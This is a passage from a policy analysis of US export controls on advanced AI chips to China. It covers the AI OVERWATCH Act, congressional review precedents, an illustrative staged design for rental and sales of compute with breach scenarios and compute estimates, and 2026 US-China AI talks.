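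Still, the charge is too broad if it covers every commercial concession. A government may accept some extra risk for a large enough gain, as it does when it lets allies buy fighter aircraft. Some trade concessions also have security value. The United States needs rare-earth magnets for weapons as well as cars, so pausing the Affiliates Rule while China paused its rare-earth controls was partly an exchange of one security measure for another. But trading a restriction away does show roughly how much the government values it. Allies who bear costs for the same restriction will notice if the government gives it up for little, and they may stop bearing those costs.

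### Laws that protect a floor

A president who considers a restriction non-negotiable today may trade it away next year. Congress can make this harder in several ways, but none can fully prevent it.

Congress can keep a restriction out of the bargaining by writing it into law. In 1998, worried about technology reaching China, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export control list to the State Department's stricter list for military goods. It did not let the president choose the list again until January 2013, and it kept the ban on satellite exports to China. Statutes are durable, but this one also held back sales to friendly countries for fourteen years.

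Certification requires officials from named agencies to sign a finding before relief begins. The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require them to certify that a Chinese buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military or intelligence services. Officials can't be sure what a buyer will do, so they would either refuse to sign, which makes the test a ban, or sign anyway, which makes it a formality. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Senate version would require findings that are somewhat easier to check, such as that the sale will not reduce American supply or give unauthorised parties remote access.

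The Russia sanctions law of 2017 requires the president to explain any relief that would significantly change policy towards Russia and to state the United States' original objectives in imposing the sanctions. A similar rule for chips would require a president to say which of the five purposes a restriction served and why that purpose no longer mattered. The AI OVERWATCH Act would send the underlying analyses to two committees of Congress but would not require anyone to publish them.

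The president has to wait while Congress reviews the proposed relief. The two earlier laws and the House's chip bill share the same basic timetable, including a longer wait for anything submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break.

| | Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (2015) | Russia sanctions review (2017) | AI OVERWATCH Act (House text, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
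| What Congress reviews | The whole agreement, once | Each termination, waiver for a person or major licence | Each licence for chips such as the H200 |
| Waiting period | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| How Congress blocks relief | A joint resolution, which the president can veto | The same | The same |
| First major test | 58 senators voted to proceed against the deal; they needed 60 | The House voted 362–53 to keep sanctions on companies tied to Oleg Deripaska; 57 senators agreed, three too few | None yet |

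Neither earlier law stopped the relief in its first big test. Congress has reviewed arms sales under a similar law since 1976, and its record there is no better. Khawam found that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales without blocking a sale. He thinks Congress's real influence comes earlier, in the 20 to 40 days when the State Department consults committees in confidence and usually holds back a sale if a senior member objects. That practice depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms for Israel despite an objection. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the chip bill because it would apply the arms-sale process to chips. If chip sales follow that record, the process would delay and publicise them more than it would prevent them.

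The June text could be weaker still because it omits the original bill's provision giving resolutions against a sale priority in both houses. Congress would have to pass a resolution and override any veto within the 30 days, and the Constitution gives the president ten of those days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to sign.

The Iran law also shows how bad drafting can turn a condition about the target's conduct into one about the president's opinion. Every 90 days, the president had to certify that Iran was complying and that the relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. In October 2017, President Trump refused to certify the second point, although inspectors were still reporting compliance. That gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not do so, and Trump left the deal seven months after his refusal.

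A bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025 would reverse the default, so that inaction would keep the restriction in place, as it would for UN sanctions under the Iran snapback. According to Congress.wiki, no advanced AI chip could go to China, with narrow exceptions, unless the Commerce Department approved the shipment and Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it. This would protect a floor well, but American negotiators could not credibly promise chip deliveries.

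### The AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Exports of H200-class chips to China and other listed countries would go through the 30-day review. Officials would have to refuse every licence, with no waiver, for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The same ban would cover any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800, so that Nvidia could not design another product to fit just under the limit. The House text would also cancel existing licences.

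In July, Senator Jim Banks had his version, which would make the ban last 18 months, added to the Senate's annual defence bill. By 4 December the measure was close to passage but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the final defence package, and that Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Bloomberg expected the text within days. A year earlier, a related bill had passed the Senate but was dropped from the final package after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

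The bill protects an odd selection of restrictions, given the five purposes. Its strictest tier applies to a list of adversaries, so it would lock in a restriction based largely on hostility. It would leave chips in friendly countries with weak security mostly to regulators. The ban on selling the best chips is easier to defend because those chips stay useful for a long time, but that reasoning does not apply to rented compute, and the package reportedly also covers Chinese firms' remote access. If the final law bans rentals outright, it will rule out the form of relief that is easiest to withdraw.

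### What a floor costs

A floor that is hard to lower leaves less relief to offer. Under the House text, the president could offer China nothing newer than H200-class chips, and BIS could not change the thresholds for at least two years after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Like any fixed limit, this one would become tighter as chips improve. If the best chip's TPP starts at 40,000 and grows by half each year, the H200 would fall from 40% of the best chip's performance to 18% in two years. China would have less reason each year to make concessions for access to H200s.

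The offer is also less certain. A Chinese company that negotiates a purchase would have to wait at least a month to learn whether Congress objects, and a Chinese diplomat would know that their American counterpart could not promise the result.

A floor of non-negotiable restrictions also has some advantages for the sender. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make a concession, because the other side stops asking for it. If Beijing knows that a president cannot lower the floor, it has less reason to press for that with threats over rare earths. A president may also find it easier to relax the remaining restrictions if opponents can see that the most dangerous items will stay restricted. Both advantages depend on keeping the floor limited to a short list of items, because a floor that covers almost everything leaves the sender with almost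 nothing to bargain with.

Khawam would replace the outright ban with review by Congress, with no emergency waiver. He argues that a ban can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have gone, while the arms-sales law has lasted fifty years because it sets a procedure and leaves the outcome open. The Senate's 18-month limit also addresses this problem. If the ban took effect in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, five months before a presidential election. Its end would reopen the question of whether to allow exports but would not itself release any chips, because BIS's own presumption of denial for these chips would still apply unless the bureau had changed it.

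## A worked design, tested on changes in relations

A sender that has set a safety floor still has to decide how to handle everything above it. The arrangement below is an illustration, not any government's policy. It has one sender, one target and round numbers, and other numbers would be just as defensible.

### Four levels of access

The safety floor applies at every level. The sender does not supply military or intelligence users, every data centre meets a security standard, providers identify their customers, and chipmaking machines stay restricted. "Chips" means H200-class chips.

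| | Full restriction | Supervised rental | Capped sales | Safety floor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender may supply | Rentals up to 12 million TPP per customer, about 758 H100s | Up to 100,000 rented chips, at most 20,000 per customer, in data centres that the sender's companies run outside the target | The same rentals, plus up to 50,000 chips sold, at most 6,250 a quarter | Any number of chips, rented or sold |
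| Conditions beyond the floor | None | Customers register in advance if their training will use over 10²⁵ operations in a quarter | The same, and sold chips stay at five named sites | None |
| Evidence | Customer checks | Automatic usage alerts and weekly totals | The same, plus location replies and quarterly inspections | Yearly security audits |
| Who opens the level | Nobody; it is the starting point | The president, once a joint panel confirms that the alerts work | The president and the legislature, after two years of rental without a serious breach | The legislature |
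| Notice if the sender withdraws without a breach | Not applicable | 180 days | 180 days for rentals; sales stop at the end of the year | One year |
| Default at expiry | No end date | Two-year term; renews if the panel's last report is clean, otherwise lapses | One-year term for sales, which stop unless the sender renews them | No end date |
| Wind-down after a serious breach | Not applicable | 30 days to serve existing users and collect data, with no training | The same, and no more deliveries | The same |

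Several entries adapt existing rules. The 12 million TPP limit comes from the US rule of November 2026, but the design counts it per customer across all providers, so that a firm can't rent 700 chips at each of ten sites. The registration threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the level above which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Under the US sales policy of January 2026, exporters already have to confirm that banned users will get no access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Fenwick, another law firm, lists a condition that bars buyers and their cloud customers from passing models trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed. The design extends this condition to rentals, so a model from an unregistered large run stays on the provider's machines until the panel has reviewed it.

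The panel has seven members, three from each government and a chair acceptable to both. The governments name all seven members and their substitutes before relief begins, so neither can block the panel by leaving seats empty. The panel decides by majority within fourteen days. A company that commits a breach loses its access. A breach is serious if the target's government directed it or if it is the second within a year. Ten days after the panel confirms a serious breach, the target returns to full restriction unless the sender's legislature votes to continue relief, so restriction is the default, as in the Iran snapback.

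The rental term is two years because shorter terms are worth less to customers. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) notes that Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences instead of a standing authorisation, which made their supply of chipmaking tools uncertain from year to year. Sales get the shorter term because sold chips can't be recovered, so the target's stock should never grow because someone forgot to make a decision.

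### Why rental comes before sales

Suppose one customer runs all its 20,000 chips on a model it has not registered. After about fifteen days it passes 10²⁵ operations. The alert reaches the sender within a day, and the provider has two more days to stop the run. At 40% utilisation the customer will have completed

10²⁵ + 20,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the customer hides the run by splitting it among several accounts, the weekly totals should expose it, but the lag grows from three days to nine.

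| Who breaks the agreement | Restoration lag | Operations completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rental customer, alert works | 3 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Half of GPT-4 |
| One rental customer, only the weekly totals catch it | 9 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Two-thirds of GPT-4 |
| Five customers pooling all 100,000 chips | 9 days | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | Two of the largest Llama 3.1 |
| The owner of 50,000 sold chips | Access never ends | 2.1 × 10²⁷ over four years | Four of Grok 4 |

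The sold chips could do 26 times as much work as the rented chips in the worst rental case, even though there are half as many of them. A sender that starts with rental can therefore learn how the target behaves while mistakes still do fairly little harm. It also gets usage records, which it would not have for chips in the target's own buildings.

The design is weaker than the table shows, for two reasons. Training at 8 bits instead of 16 could nearly double the work done during the lag. A customer could also stay just under the limit each quarter and continue from its last checkpoint, reaching 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year without triggering an alert. The provider could compare successive runs to detect this, but it would have to look more closely at its customers' work.

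The design would also have to allow more chips and customers for a large target. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026, so a cap of 100,000 would be a poor offer. With ten times as many of both, a coordinated breach could reach 8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

American policy in 2026 followed the opposite sequence, opening sales of the H200 in January and restricting rentals in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that "the remote access has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China has ordered few H200s, so this sequence has done little harm so far. But if orders picked up,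 the United States would be supplying compute mainly as sold chips, which it could not take back.

### Five changes in relations

| What changes | Starting level | Moves | Where access ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations improve and the target keeps the conditions | Full restriction | Rental once the panel confirms the alerts work; first sales 24 months later; last of eight batches after 45 months | Capped sales, or safety floor only if the legislature agrees |
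| The sender alleges a violation but can't prove it | Supervised rental | Day 3: the customer's large runs stop. Day 17: the panel reports | Supervised rental, with or without that customer |
| An unrelated dispute breaks out | Capped sales | Sales lapse at the end of the year; rentals continue unless the sender gives 180 days' notice | Supervised rental or full restriction |
| A new government takes office in the sender | Capped sales | The same steps as in an unrelated dispute | Supervised rental or full restriction |
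| The target refuses checks | Capped sales | Day 7: deliveries and large training runs stop. Day 21: the 30-day wind-down begins | Full restriction from day 51, with up to 50,000 chips still in the target |

**Relations improve.** The target needs almost four years to receive all 50,000 chips, by which time H200s will be old. The sender could keep the offer attractive by renting out fewer, newer chips with the same total computing power, but a target with a growing chip industry may still lose interest. The last move, to unlimited sales, is the riskiest for the sender because it can take back very little afterward. It should allow unlimited sales only if it could accept the target keeping everything it buys, even after relations sour again.

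**An unproven allegation.** Suppose the alert puts a run at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the customer says the true figure is 9 × 10²⁴. Both the provider and the customer could be honest, since the provider may have overestimated utilisation. The run stops and the panel examines the logs. If it clears the customer, the run resumes from its checkpoint and the sender refunds the rent for the lost days. If the panel can't decide, that customer's large runs stay paused but everyone else's access continues.

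The design fails in this case if a developer uses the rented chips for its registered work and trains the forbidden model at home on Huawei or smuggled chips. Usage alerts cover only the rented chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates supplied about a quarter of China's compute in late 2026. The conditions therefore only indirectly affect what the target does with its own compute.

**An unrelated dispute.** If the governments fall out over tariffs or a collision at sea, the sender's mildest response is to let sales lapse at the end of the year while rentals continue. It can go further, but only with 180 days' notice, twice what data centres serving Chinese companies got under the November 2026 rule. In that time the rented chips could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the estimate for training Grok 4, though customers would still have to register their large runs.

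No sender would accept such a delay if it expected a war, so the agreement needs an emergency clause that lets the sender cut off access at once. Because the sender alone would decide when to use the clause, the target will suspect that any serious quarrel could count as an emergency. The best the drafters can do is define an emergency narrowly, for instance as an armed attack on the sender or an ally.

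**A new government.** A president who dislikes the agreement can end it by giving notice, but can't end it on a false claim that the target broke it unless a majority of the panel is persuaded. One who wants warmer relations can't move straight to unlimited sales. The more likely problem is delay. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department held up the rental restrictions for a year, although President Trump had approved them three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China. Under the design, the restriction would return ten days after a confirmed serious breach, even if an agency was reluctant. But a legislature that shares the president's wishes can vote to continue relief, and a later one can repeal the whole arrangement.

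**Refused checks.** If guards turn inspectors away from one of the five sites, the target has a week to admit them. If it doesn't, the panel has four days to confirm the refusal, and then the ten-day period starts. The refusal itself counts as a serious breach, so the sender doesn't have to prove what the site was hiding. The sold chips stay where they are and could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year unmonitored. The target would lose access to twice as many rented chips, which is why the design caps sales at half of rentals. This should deter a government that wants computing power in general, but it won't deter one that needs 50,000 chips for a single secret project and has planned for the loss.

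Cutting off existing customers is also hard on them, and governments often avoid it. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) required licences for new supplies to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but let bona fide data-centre operators continue existing operations.

### Compared with simpler policies

A permanent ban leaves a violator with no legally supplied compute at all, which no staged design can match. It also gives the target nothing to lose by misbehaving. Suppose the target's compliance is worth 20 to the sender and a violation using the sender's chips would cost it 100. If p is the chance of a violation, relief beats a ban when

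20(1 − p) > 100p, or p < 17%.

If sales raise the loss from a violation to 500, p has to be below 4%. A sender that expects the target to cheat should prefer the ban, and one that is unsure might try rental but not sales.

Case-by-case discretion handles surprises better than fixed levels because officials can consider a buyer's history, the state of relations and the latest intelligence together. But the target of a restriction can't work towards an unwritten standard. The Carnegie Endowment warned that separate deals with each country would require thousands of licensing decisions, and that the backlog could cut off exports by accident. The four levels require fewer decisions, but they still need people to staff the panel and inspect the sites.

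Open sales would be easiest to run and would please chipmakers most, but they would leave the sender with the least to withdraw. A million H200s, roughly what US policy allowed China in 2026, could perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations over four years, twenty times as many as the 50,000 chips in the design could. Supporters of open sales think this risk is worth taking to keep the target's developers dependent on American chips. If they are right that sales create dependence, the capped design should also create some.

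### Other proposals

Most published plans for conditional access to compute exclude China, the hardest target. Carnegie's version of country tiers would have kept China barred while giving companies in the middle tier a licence-free allowance of about 300 H100-equivalents that doubled each year for three years. Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also excludes China, because a determined state might defeat the chips' security features. Its proposal for other countries had a precedent, since BIS had already made one type of data-centre authorisation depend on showing that the chips had not left the country. The design here tightly caps chip sales because the target country might defeat the security features. This concern applies less to rentals, because the chips never enter the target country.

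Draft treaties are much stricter than this design. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that DeepSeek-V3 exceeded. The design here would only require customers to register runs, and only from 10²⁵ operations.

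The draft would bind both governments equally and cover chips they make at home. This would close the gap that lets a target train a forbidden model on its own chips, and China could hardly call the draft a measure against a competitor. But it would require far more intrusive checks, in American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, and its authors concede that the political will does not yet exist. Access also would not change with diplomatic relations, because the draft aims to halt dangerous development everywhere until it can proceed safely.

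In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to check rules on large-scale AI, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They found the approach promising but noted that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. The design avoids most of these technologies by relying on billing records at the sender's own cloud companies, so it covers only activity at those companies.

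### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but have not yet agreed on any limits to compute. In September 2026, the eighth round of their trade consultations was the first to include AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

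These announcements commit the two governments to exchanging views, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

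Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its limits on rented compute. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also said he opposed strong regulation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control. The most specific result, which Bessent described the next day, was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The principle is worthwhile, but no usage record or data-centre inspection could show whether either army follows it.

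The incident channel could eventually carry usage alerts and replies, once both sides agree what counts as an incident and how soon the other must answer. Holding the dialogue within trade consultations is more of a problem because the same officials negotiate tariffs and farm purchases, and could easily give up a safety condition in exchange for something unrelated. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
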